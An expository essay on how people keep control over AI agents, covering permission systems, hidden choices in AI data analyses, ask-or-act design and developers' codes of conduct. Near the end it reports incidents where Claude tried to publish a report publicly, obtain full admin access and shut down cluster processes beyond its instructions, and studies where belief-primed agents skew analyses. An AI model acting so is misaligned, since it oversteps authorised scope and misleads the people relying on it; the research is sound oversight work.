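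One remedy is to let people practise on cases with known results. A bank could let its credit analysts try out different settings on old loans that customers have since repaid or defaulted on. The analysts could then check how well each setting did, and their mistakes would cost nobody any money. This practice wouldn't prepare them for borrowers unlike those in the old files, the cases in which Barbosa and Barbosa expect trial and error to work worst.

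### Settings that do nothing

People can also feel in control when they are not. A user has actual control when her actions change the result, or limit the system, in the way she intends. Felt control is her impression that they do. Engineers have long known that the two can differ. For example, some pedestrian crossings have buttons that do not affect the signal.

*The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) describes an interview study and an online study of how people respond to settings for their social media feeds. The settings, such as a slider for how popular the posts should be, were supposed to change which posts people saw. The slider worked for some people and selected posts at random for others. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked, which is why the paper calls such settings placebos. When the feed wasn't what they expected,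 they often blamed themselves, even if the control was random.

The size of this effect is now in doubt. Hsu and colleagues tested the idea again with 762 US adults, who each browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, some had a working popularity slider, some had a random one, and some had a button that only swapped the first two threads. Average satisfaction differed between any two groups by at most the equivalent of about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. In the 2018 research, the random slider had raised satisfaction by about 1 point. Further experiments with Twitter users also found little difference.

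Hsu and colleagues suggest one reason for the gap. In the earlier research, people saw only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider helped by showing them more. The newer feed let people scroll as far as they liked. If so, part of the original effect wasn't a placebo effect. But a minute of idle browsing is a weak test of how people feel about a tool they depend on for work.

Fewer than a third of the people with the random slider used it. Those who did were slightly more likely to feel in control, and Hsu and colleagues think this was because they expected the slider to improve the feed. In the experiments with Twitter users, people who had a slider but didn't use it also felt more in control, but were no more satisfied. They may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while those who used the slider meant that they had changed it. A survey that asks workers whether they "feel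 in control" of an AI system also mixes these two meanings.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) offers another reason not to assume that any choice will make people overestimate their control. In its 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, choosing (between lottery tickets with the same odds, for example) rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless the choice actually improved their chances.

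These results are consistent with each other if false control depends partly on how hard the outcome is to check. One lottery ticket is obviously as good as another, but few people can tell whether a feed contains exactly as many popular posts as they asked for. A data analysis is also hard to check, so when a setting has no effect on an estimate, the office manager may conclude that she set it wrongly and never report the fault.

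She can test whether the setting works by moving it to an extreme. If she tells the agent that every trip is essential and it still finds €40,000 of savings in cancelled trips, the setting has no effect.

People may also feel in control because they trust the system. Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2023), in *Human-in-Control*, propose that workers judge whether delegation will succeed by both how much they trust AI to do the task and how much direct control they have over it. They report no data, but their theory would explain how a worker could feel comfortable with a system she has few ways to correct. High scores for felt control would then partly measure trust in the system.

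### What people allow an agent to do

Control becomes a practical problem when AI agents ask people for permission to read files, send messages or spend money. The software behind these requests varies widely. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

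*Losing and Reclaiming Control* notes, citing earlier security research, that even ordinary permission dialogs often don't make clear what they grant. Agents add to the confusion because a user may regard several different things as a boundary: a written rule that the model reads, a technical barrier that covers only some files, or a habit the user has inferred from watching the agent. For example, an agent that has asked before each of its last ten deletions may have no rule that makes it ask before the next one.

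*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, reports that even software practitioners often understand agents mainly through their visible behaviour. When they grant permission, they care whether the action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. They can't learn any of this from a simple choice between "allow" and "deny".

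*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. Examples of overreach included reading private messages, permanently deleting an old timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

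One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by writing its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Time spent deciding |
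|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Review by an AI model first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of actions, about 20 percentage points less than people who had to approve each action, after adjustment for differences between actions. Their difference from the second group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People reported high control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them.

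The rules gave little protection because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then often said yes when asked. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. The other 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them.

Access to private information shows this most clearly. Choosing "never" for that category would have blocked only overreach, but participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Of those 23, 17 then let the assistant read private messages. Two others had chosen "allow", so the assistant read the messages for 19 of the 35 (54 per cent). Among people who had to approve each action, it read them for 12 of 34 (35 per cent).

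Yan's study cannot explain why people who wrote rules were more willing to approve the actions. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything dangerous. The actions were also imaginary, so no real messages were at risk.

Approving overreach isn't always a loss of control, either. All 31 people in the third group who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The call wasn't part of the task, but many travellers would be glad of it, and people with final authority are free to accept something they didn't ask for. A loss of control is harder to rule out when people change their minds. Before the simulated day began, participants had said what they would want the assistant to do in several example cases. In 56 cases, participants who had answered "never" were later asked to approve the same action because of an "ask" rule, and they approved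 it in 24.

A firm rule can also fail, for reasons a non-expert cannot see. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort software tools into categories so it could apply people's rules to them. On a deliberately difficult set of tools, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of those it should have covered. The experiment with participants avoided this problem because Yan had checked every category by hand. In a real product, someone who has set "never delete anything" might reasonably feel safe while the software treats a tool that deletes things as harmless.

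Yan recommends showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it. The system could also suggest narrower rules based on their answers, such as always allowing messages to a colleague whose messages they have approved several times. The experiment didn't test either idea. The first would help people see what they are agreeing to. The second could save them a lot of requests, but if they had approved the earlier messages without reading them, the rule would give lasting permission based on approvals they hadn't considered.

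## The decisions hidden inside a data analysis

An AI agent's permission requests are usually about visible actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Data analysis also involves choices that change the result, but these wouldn't normally trigger a request because they don't delete or send anything.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI system which of two suppliers is more punctual. Each has made ten deliveries. Supplier A was two days late nine times and 32 days late once, an average of five days. Supplier B was four days late every time. B has the lower average, so the system ranks it first. But if the system treats the 32-day delay as an outlier (an extreme value that distorts the result) and drops it, A's average falls to two days and A comes first.

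Both calculations are correct, but the manager can't tell from the delivery dates alone which is more useful. If a port strike caused the long delay, she can learn little about A from it. If A forgot the order, the delay may be the most important fact in the file. The choice also depends on her own business. With five days of stock in the warehouse, B's delays never stop production, while A's long delay stopped it for 27 days. If her customers cancel after three days, she loses every order with B and only one in ten with A.

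A manager who sees only the ranking still has final authority over the contract. But she has no particular reason to reject the recommendation, because she doesn't know that excluding one delivery from the analysis would have reversed it.

### A judgement at every step

In the four-stage model of automation, all of this happens before the decision stage. Yet every step of the analysis requires a judgement:

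| Step | What the analyst has to settle | In the supplier comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | What the result should measure | Does "punctual" mean a short average delay or few serious delays? |
| Selecting data | Which cases and dates to include | Do orders from before A changed its haulage firm count? |
| Handling gaps and outliers | What to do with missing or extreme values | Does the 32-day delay stay in? |
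| Choosing a measure or model | How to turn the data into a number | Mean delay, median delay, or share of deliveries over three days late? |
| Summarising | What to tell the reader | Only the ranking, or the long delay as well? |

Some of these choices look like technicalities. The median, or middle value, is two days for A and four for B, so ranking by the median puts A first even with every delivery included. An order that never arrived has no delivery date, so software that averages only recorded delivery times will leave it out, making the supplier that lost it look better.

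Other choices depend on what a single word in the request means. "Late" can mean after the date the supplier first promised, or after a date both sides agreed on later. A supplier that regularly phones to postpone is unreliable by the first definition but punctual by the second.

The choices also multiply, so three reasonable options at each of five steps make 243 possible analyses. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths". In a multiverse analysis, researchers run many of these combinations and compare the results.

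### Twenty-nine teams, one dataset

Experts make different choices even when they all want the right answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. Each team chose its own method. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and all the referees they had met in their professional careers.

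The teams' estimates, as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 (slightly fewer red cards for players with dark skin) to 2.93 (far more), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link, all in the direction of more red cards for players with dark skin, and nine found no significant link. Of the 29 estimates, 24 lay between 1.02 and 1.48, and the two highest were very imprecise, so the full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. But anyone who had hired one of these teams at random would have had almost a one in three chance of hearing that the data showed no clear link.

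The teams differed partly in which other facts they adjusted for, such as a player's position or age, and used 21 different combinations. Some adjusted for the player's club or league. The data included only each player's club and league at the time of collection, but the red cards came from his whole career, so this adjustment could link a card to a club he joined years later. One team leader found that it might explain why some teams had no significant result.

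Better analysts might not have solved the problem. The teams' expertise, their earlier beliefs about referees, and the ratings they gave each other's methods did little to explain the differences.

### AI agents make different choices too

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) tested whether AI would find the best method, as a company might hope. They had 150 agents, running on two of Anthropic's Claude models, each independently answer six questions about ten years of trading in a large US stock-market fund.

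One question was how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it had risen by 6.1 per cent a year, while agents that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6 per cent. Both answers can be right, because shares had become more expensive. The choice of measure accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the agents' estimates. A more capable model would make fewer errors, but the choice between dollars and shares would remain.

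The choice of AI product can also determine what an analysis measures, without anyone noticing. When Gao and Xiao gave agents the same task, 34 of the 35 running on OpenAI's Codex models counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A company that used only Codex would have received nearly the same answer every time and might have mistaken the consistency for accuracy.

Having agents check each other's work didn't help much. After one round of written reviews, the agents' estimates were almost as far apart as before. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five highest-rated reports, and many agents copied what they saw. For trading volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The prompts were simple, and a better-designed review might do more. But a second agent's agreement after reading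 the first agent's report is weak evidence that the first chose well.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that even a single model with fixed settings can give different results from one run to the next. The paper recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers. It tested only code that the models wrote in one attempt. An agent can run and correct its code, which should remove some of the differences caused by errors, but not those caused by reasonable choices.

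### How a request steers the result

The wording of a request can influence which of the reasonable analyses a user gets. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, including the one about red cards. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate but varied the rest of the prompt. Some prompts called the hypothesis plausible or implausible. Others told the agent to look for evidence supporting it, and the strongest encouraged the agent to keep searching until it found some.

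The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical prompt and the one that pushed hardest for support. A separate AI system checked each analysis and passed 67 per cent of them. Excluding those that failed narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

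*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found a clearer effect of beliefs. The researchers gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and picked one to report. Agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration increased support for welfare, while those with the opposite belief tended to report a decrease. The gap between the two groups was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had studied the same data. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with people's attitudes.

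The agents' logs show how this happened. Two agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same negative result from a simple model. One treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response is defensible, but an agent that looks for problems only when a result contradicts its beliefs will tend to end up with a result that supports them.

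The long search probably explains why beliefs mattered more here than in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues. Agents with opposing beliefs had almost identical results in the first of ten rounds, and their results diverged as they tried more models. A purchasing manager who asks once for a comparison of suppliers A and B may therefore get a fairly neutral answer. If she says she expects B to win and keeps asking for improvements until it does, she may get an analysis that favours B and looks sound, even though nobody has falsified anything.

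### What the finished report leaves out

Checking the report for errors may not catch this. Miao and colleagues had reviewers look for errors serious enough to make a result untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 86 per cent of the 160 analyses. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three found no such error in 31 (78 per cent). That figure is approximate because the human reviewers often disagreed. They passed analyses from both sides of each question.

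The reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper gives: the outcome, the sample, the adjustments and the model. They did not see the other 99 models the agent had tried. The reported analysis could be sound and still be the one out of a hundred that best suited the agent's belief.

Reports can also leave out choices that the analyst made. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, compared the code and the written reports from 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the red-card data. They could recover about 64 per cent of the decisions in the AI analyses from the text alone, and 53 per cent of those in the human ones. By a stricter measure, 7 to 9 per cent of decisions appeared in the code but not in the text. These figures are uncertain because a language model matched the text to the code, and in one comparison, using a different model roughly doubled the share of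 decisions counted as unmentioned. On this evidence, AI reports are no worse than human ones at disclosing decisions, but an employee can also answer questions about what she remembers doing.

The choices a paper doesn't discuss may be the ones that matter most. Gao and Xiao had AI agents reanalyze ten papers from a leading management journal in a total of 1,755 ways. The agents reproduced every original result, so the papers had reported their calculations correctly. But many of the choices most able to overturn a conclusion received little or no discussion. Five papers also contained an assurance about the strength of their results that their data did not support. Choices that authors had discussed and defended often held up. The sample was small and only partly random, so it doesn't show how common these problems are in research generally.

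An internal business report usually gets far less scrutiny than a journal article. If peer reviewers miss the choices hidden in an analysis, a manager working from a ranking under a deadline is unlikely to find them on her own.

### Tools that let people change the analysis

One remedy is for the software to list its assumptions and let the user edit them. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) began with a study of 15 people analysing data with ChatGPT. Over a third of their prompts were attempts to steer the AI, and 36 prompts corrected an assumption it had made. Participants lost track of old assumptions in the long conversations and asked for an undo button.

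The researchers then built three tools:

- **A chat tool** did the whole task at once. It listed its assumptions, but users could change them only by sending another message.
- **A tool that worked in phases** first showed its assumptions about the relevant columns of data, then a plan, then the code. Users could edit each of these.
- **A tool that worked in steps** divided the task into small parts and showed editable assumptions and code for one part at a time.

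Users of all three tools could read the code and inspect intermediate results, such as a cleaned table. The two editable tools also let them select a line of code and ask what it did.

One task was to find the five highest-rated products by Nivea. Without help, the AI missed products listed under Nivea's sub-brands. In a chat, the user has to notice the gap and explain it. If the software shows its assumption about which brands count as Nivea, she can correct it before the software produces a list.

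Eighteen people used each tool for two tasks. They felt more in control with the two editable tools and found it easier to check the results and fix mistakes. One said that when they couldn't edit the assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But the editable tools didn't make people measurably faster or more successful.

The number of times people declared a task finished too early is more informative than the success rate, because the experimenter gave them hints when they did so, and all but seven of the 108 attempts eventually succeeded. In 31 attempts, people said they had finished while a mistake remained: 13 times with the chat tool, ten with the tool that worked in phases and eight with the one that worked in steps. This trend favours the editable tools, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance. Kazemitabaar and colleagues say future work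 should measure actual control as well as the feeling of it.

These participants also had advantages that a purchasing manager lacks. They all knew Python, the language of the generated code, and the researchers had told them to look for the AI's mistakes. They still missed mistakes in more than a quarter of their attempts. The researchers had picked tasks that the AI always got wrong on its own, and newer models would probably get some of them right. The tasks also had correct answers, whereas a manager can't learn from the code whether a 32-day delay should count.

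When users changed an early assumption, the software regenerated everything that followed and discarded their later edits, so some users avoided making corrections. A useful tool would let the manager put the 32-day delay back in without losing her other changes.

### Showing alternative results side by side

Editable assumptions help most when the user already suspects that one of them matters. Another approach is to run the alternatives and show her what changes. Gao and Xiao divided this work among several agents. One lists the choices in an analysis, a second rules out options it judges invalid, a third runs the remaining combinations and a fourth checks the code. The user can then see how many of the analyses support the original conclusion and which choices it depends on. For one of the ten papers, the conclusion held in 58 per cent of the analyses that used the original definition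 of the outcome and in 2 per cent of those that used an alternative.

A typical paper took about three hours of agent time and cost $56, so a company could afford this for any important decision. But ruling out invalid options is itself a judgement. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with another company's model, the overall verdict matched for only six of the ten papers. They leave people to decide what it means when a conclusion depends on one choice.

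Miao and colleagues propose reducing the comparison to one number, the m-value, which is the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If only ten in 100 plausible analyses put supplier A first, a report that puts A first has an m-value of about 0.1. A low value gives the manager a reason to ask why the analyst chose that method, though it doesn't mean the report is wrong.

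The m-value's usefulness depends on the range of analyses behind it, and AI agents seem to explore a narrower range than people do. All 150 agents in the trading study used the same general approach to estimate change over time, while 58 per cent of human teams in an earlier study of similar questions used a different one. The instructions may have encouraged this, but if agents never try a method that many experts use, an ordinary human analysis can look extreme.

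Seeing all the results also brings back the problem of choosing the one you like. If the screen shows that A wins without the outlier and B wins with it, a manager who prefers A can find a reason to exclude the outlier. Balaji and colleagues therefore designed their viewer to show the options for each choice and the code behind them, but not which way an option moves the result. The viewer does show which choices account for most of the variation in the results. A reviewer can then spend her time on those choices and judge the options on their merits.

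Their work also suggests that the number of choices worth reviewing can be manageable. The red-card analyses contained 317 choices, but only 17 came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided them substantially. But rare choices can matter too, and Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested the viewer with users. It would be hard to hide from the manager how a choice affects her two suppliers, since she could work out the effect of one outlier in her head. She could still guard against her own preference by deciding how to treat long delays before she sees the ranking.

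### How much control analysts want

People who analyse data for a living wanted help before today's agents existed, but didn't want to hand over the whole job. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) reports a May 2020 survey of 217 people who worked on data science projects at a large IT company. The survey divided projects into ten stages and offered five levels of automation, from none to full. Most respondents had no automation at the time. The median preference was the middle level, at which the system makes suggestions and a person directs the work.

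Some respondents still wanted no automation for defining the problem and checking the finished model with the people who would use it. Those two stages determine what question the analysis answers and whether the answer is useful. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it covered software that builds predictive models and was conducted more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Only 75 people completed all of it.

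Suggestions about method are harder to get right than help with code. Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, watched 13 analysts work on the red-card data with what looked like an AI assistant. A researcher behind the scenes chose and timed the suggestions, with help from language models. Some suggestions helped with execution, such as code to find missing values. Others helped with planning, such as a note that a player's age might also affect how many red cards he gets.

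The analysts could benefit from planning suggestions, but how helpful they found the suggestions depended on when they came and what the analysts already knew. The analysts mostly wanted to finish quickly, while the suggestions encouraged them to be thorough. Gu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which analysts were often unaware that they had alternatives. An assistant that only answers questions can't help with a choice the analyst doesn't know she is making, but raising every alternative will irritate an analyst with a deadline.

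How much control people want depends on what they know. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed research on AI systems that help people analyse data and explain their results. People trained in analysis wanted to define every step for the AI to carry out, and would not accept a system that did the whole analysis and recommended a decision. Experts in other fields, such as medicine, wanted to know the system's methods before trusting it. Laypeople were mostly content with results alone, so the people least able to spot a hidden choice may also be the least likely to ask about it. However, only twelve of the reviewed papers had tested a system on its intended expert users.

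More control also means more work. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, overloaded people either accept whatever the AI recommends or stop using it. Choosing settings can also lead to what they call customisation bias, in which people trust a system too much because they wrongly believe its output reflects their own knowledge. A manager who has set the time period and the definition of "late" may regard the ranking as her own work, although the system made the other choices. This would fit the forecasting experiments in which people who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts thought more highly of it.

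Studies rarely separate control of the analysis from control of the decision, as Ziadeh and Knoche also note, so designers have little evidence about which one people want. Someone who says she wants to "stay in control" may want to choose the statistical method, or she may only want to decide whether to sign the contract. A designer who guesses wrong may give her dozens of settings she doesn't want, or just a ranking and an "approve" button when she wanted to choose the method.

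A middle course is to let the system run the alternatives and bring the manager only the choices that change the answer. This works best when a few choices dominate, as with trading volume. For three of the six questions in that study, no single choice explained more than about a fifth of the variation. In such cases, the system should show her the spread of results. For the two suppliers, the manager needs only one more sentence with her ranking: B has the shorter average delay, but A would come first without its one 32-day delay. She can then phone A and ask what happened.

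## When an AI assistant should ask, act or wait for approval

An AI assistant comparing the two suppliers could ask the purchasing manager whether to count the 32-day delay. If it also asked about every other choice in the analysis, she would end up designing the analysis herself and doing much of the work she wanted to delegate. If it asks nothing, she gets her ranking quickly, but the assistant decides whether to count the delay, and that choice determines which supplier comes first.

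### Weighing a question against a guess

Designers of office software faced this problem long before today's AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask whether she wanted help, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment for her to edit.

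Horvitz compares these options by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Some invented numbers, in seconds of the user's time compared with doing nothing, show how this works:

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | Saves 60 | Costs 30 |
| LookOut asks | Saves 50 | Costs 10 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0 | 0 |

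If *p* is the probability that she wants an appointment, asking is worth 50*p* − 10(1 − *p*) seconds on average, which is positive when *p* is above 17 per cent. Acting is worth 60*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which is more than asking when *p* is above 67 per cent. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 17 per cent, ask between 17 and 67 per cent, and act above that. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else and an unwanted calendar would waste 60 seconds of her time instead of 30, the threshold for acting rises to 83 per cent.

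Doing nothing is rarely useful once someone has given an assistant a task, so the assistant has to choose between asking and acting. If asking would reliably prevent the mistake, Horvitz's comparison implies that the assistant should ask when the chance of choosing wrongly, multiplied by the harm from the mistake, is greater than the burden of asking.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant has misunderstood what the manager means by "late", and that correcting the comparison would take her 60 minutes. Guessing would then lose her six minutes on average. Answering a question would take her two minutes, so the assistant should ask. With these figures, a question is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 3.3 per cent.

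If she could undo the mistake in five minutes, guessing would take up only half a minute of her time on average. The assistant should go ahead and record its choice, unless the chance of a mistake is above 40 per cent.

The record is important because she can undo only the mistakes she notices. Suppose she loses five minutes to a mistake she notices and still loses 60 to one she misses. With the same 10 per cent chance of a mistake, asking her first is better if she would miss more than about 27 per cent of them. She is more likely to notice a mistake if the assistant says at the top of the report, rather than in a log file she never opens, that it counted delays from the first promised date.

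### Estimating the costs

The arithmetic is easy, but an assistant seldom knows the numbers to use. It may not notice that it has made a choice, and how much harm a mistake would do may depend on facts that aren't in the file, such as the manager's stock. It can sometimes avoid having to estimate the numbers by running both versions and asking only if the ranking changes.

How disruptive a question is depends on when it arrives. Horvitz found that the longer a message was, up to a limit, the longer people took before they were ready for help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. With an agent that works for hours, waiting for an answer can do more harm than the interruption. If the agent stops to ask at two o'clock and the manager is in a meeting until four, she loses two hours of its work. It could spend that time on the parts of the analysis that don't depend on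 her answer.

LookOut also did less when it was unsure. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. An assistant that isn't sure what "punctual" means could similarly list each supplier's delays without ranking them. The manager would then make the decision herself without having to answer a question, although she would have slightly more work.

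When a user ignored a question, LookOut waited a while and then withdrew without scheduling anything. That was a safe default because the user could easily add a missing appointment. An agent halfway through moving a company's files might do more harm by stopping than by finishing, so its designers need to decide what it should do if nobody answers.

### Users who want to make the choice themselves

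The short rule includes only the losses from mistakes. But people who value making a decision for its own sake lose something whenever the assistant decides, even if it chooses what they would have chosen. To include this, the assistant can add the value of making the choice to the expected loss from a mistake, and ask when the total is greater than the burden of asking.

In the example of the mistake that takes five minutes to undo, acting without asking lost an average of half a minute, and asking took two minutes. The assistant should now ask the manager whenever making the choice herself is worth more than a minute and a half to her. If choosing a supplier is worth ten minutes to her, the assistant should ask even when it is certain of her answer.

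Taking into account the user's wish to decide makes the biggest difference as AI improves. If only mistakes count, an assistant that makes fewer of them should ask fewer questions, and one that makes none should never ask. But the user's wish to decide doesn't shrink with the error rate. A designer who measures only errors will therefore gradually take decisions away from people who wanted to keep them, and will see only improvement in the measurements.

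For other people, making the choice themselves has negative value. In the lottery experiments by Freundt and colleagues, 27.1 per cent of participants would pay to have somebody else choose. If a user would give up five minutes to avoid a choice, even the mistake that wastes an hour no longer justifies the question. Asking saves six minutes on average, and subtracting the five leaves one, which is less than the two minutes the question takes.

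The value also varies between decisions for the same person. The manager may care who gets the contract but not what the spreadsheet is called. LookOut let users set the two thresholds, or the values behind them, but it handled only one kind of task. A general assistant would do better to find out which decisions a person wants to make herself than to ask how often she likes being interrupted.

### Five roles for the user

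Which questions reach the user depends largely on which of the five roles described by Feng and colleagues she has. The supplier comparison could work under any of them:

| Role | What the agent does | What it leaves to the person | In the supplier comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Acts on command | Directing every action | She tells it to calculate each supplier's median delay |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the person | A share of the work, and the freedom to edit the agent's part or take over at any point | She sorts out the unusual deliveries while it does the calculations |
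| Consultant | Leads the work | Answering questions about her expertise and preferences | It asks whether a port strike explains the long delay |
| Approver | Does the work and stops only for failures, risky steps or conditions she has set | Giving or refusing permission at those points | It asks before it emails the suppliers |
| Observer | Plans and does everything | Reading the activity log and using an emergency off-switch | She learns from the log that it has placed an order |

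The consultant's role suits someone who wants to delegate the laborious part of an analysis but keep the judgements in it, because the agent asks about preferences as well as risks. However, the role doesn't guarantee final authority. An agent could ask the manager what she thinks of the delay and then award the contract itself. She would need the consultant's role during the analysis and a rule that the agent can't award the contract without her approval.

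An approver is less likely to hear about the 32-day delay, because leaving out one row of a table is neither a failure nor an obviously risky action. Feng and colleagues do let approvers set conditions before the agent starts. The manager could tell the agent to stop whenever excluding a delivery would change the ranking, but she would have to foresee that this could happen.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the five roles in its risk ratings and calls for stricter governance as the agent's autonomy rises. That is sensible as long as people perform the roles the design gives them. Feng and colleagues list preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for the approver's role, because a person who approves everything without reading it is in practice an observer.

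### What developers publish about the user's authority

Three large developers have published general rules for how their models should treat the people they work for. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) sets out the values and priorities that Anthropic uses in training Claude. OpenAI (2025) calls its rules the Model Spec, and this comparison uses the 27 October 2025 version. In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the models Microsoft builds itself.

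| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Stay within what people have asked for and authorised | Stay within bounds and control side effects | Fail a task rather than break the rules to finish it |
| **The user's decisions** | Raise concerns, but respect people's right to decide matters that are theirs | Give users what they need to decide for themselves | Put human control above the model's autonomy |
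| **Disclosure** | Be honest about what it did, how sure it is and what went wrong | Express uncertainty and state assumptions | Communicate understandably and don't hide reasoning |
| **Stopping** | Don't undermine appropriate human oversight | Don't pursue evading shutdown as a goal | Never resist correction or shutdown |

Askell and Carlsmith come closest to Horvitz's reasoning. They acknowledge that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and suggest that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices easy to see and reverse. They want special caution before destructive actions, when pausing is most likely to be worth the time. They also want Claude to generally put safety, which includes not undermining human oversight, ahead of being helpful if the two conflict.

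In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also says that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details on its own, "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Controlling side effects makes sense for an agent that sends emails, but an analysis can mislead a manager without having any. The Model Spec also says that a model should express uncertainty and give people "the information they need to make their own informed decisions", which is more relevant to her. The sentence about supplier A's 32-day delay is an example of such information.

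Others besides the user also have authority over the assistant. OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then those of users, an order it calls the chain of command. If a software company sets its purchasing assistant to drop all outliers, the manager may be unable to change that by asking the assistant. Anthropic has a similar order.

Microsoft's draft code focuses more on keeping powerful AI under control than on everyday questions. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that a model would have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, to address the concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. An agent that couldn't reach a supplier's records without getting around an access restriction would have to report that it had failed. *Microsoft floats rules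 for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) also describes the draft's ban on hiding reasoning, which could help a manager find hidden choices. But a model can disclose all its reasoning and still bury the important choice deep in a long document.

None of these documents is evidence of what a model does. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not used its draft in training at the time of publication and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats how much Claude's constitution changes the model's behaviour as an open question.

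*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents among the company's staff in which Claude did not keep to the rule on scope. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. In the third, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. An automated check stopped all three attempts. Anthropic chose these examples to show that the check works, so they aren't evidence of how often Claude exceeds its instructions.

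### What people do with approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In 2026 users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People can have opinions about a plan, and rejecting it early saves work. Many of these rejections may also have been requests for small changes, so the two rates don't measure attention alone.

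Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

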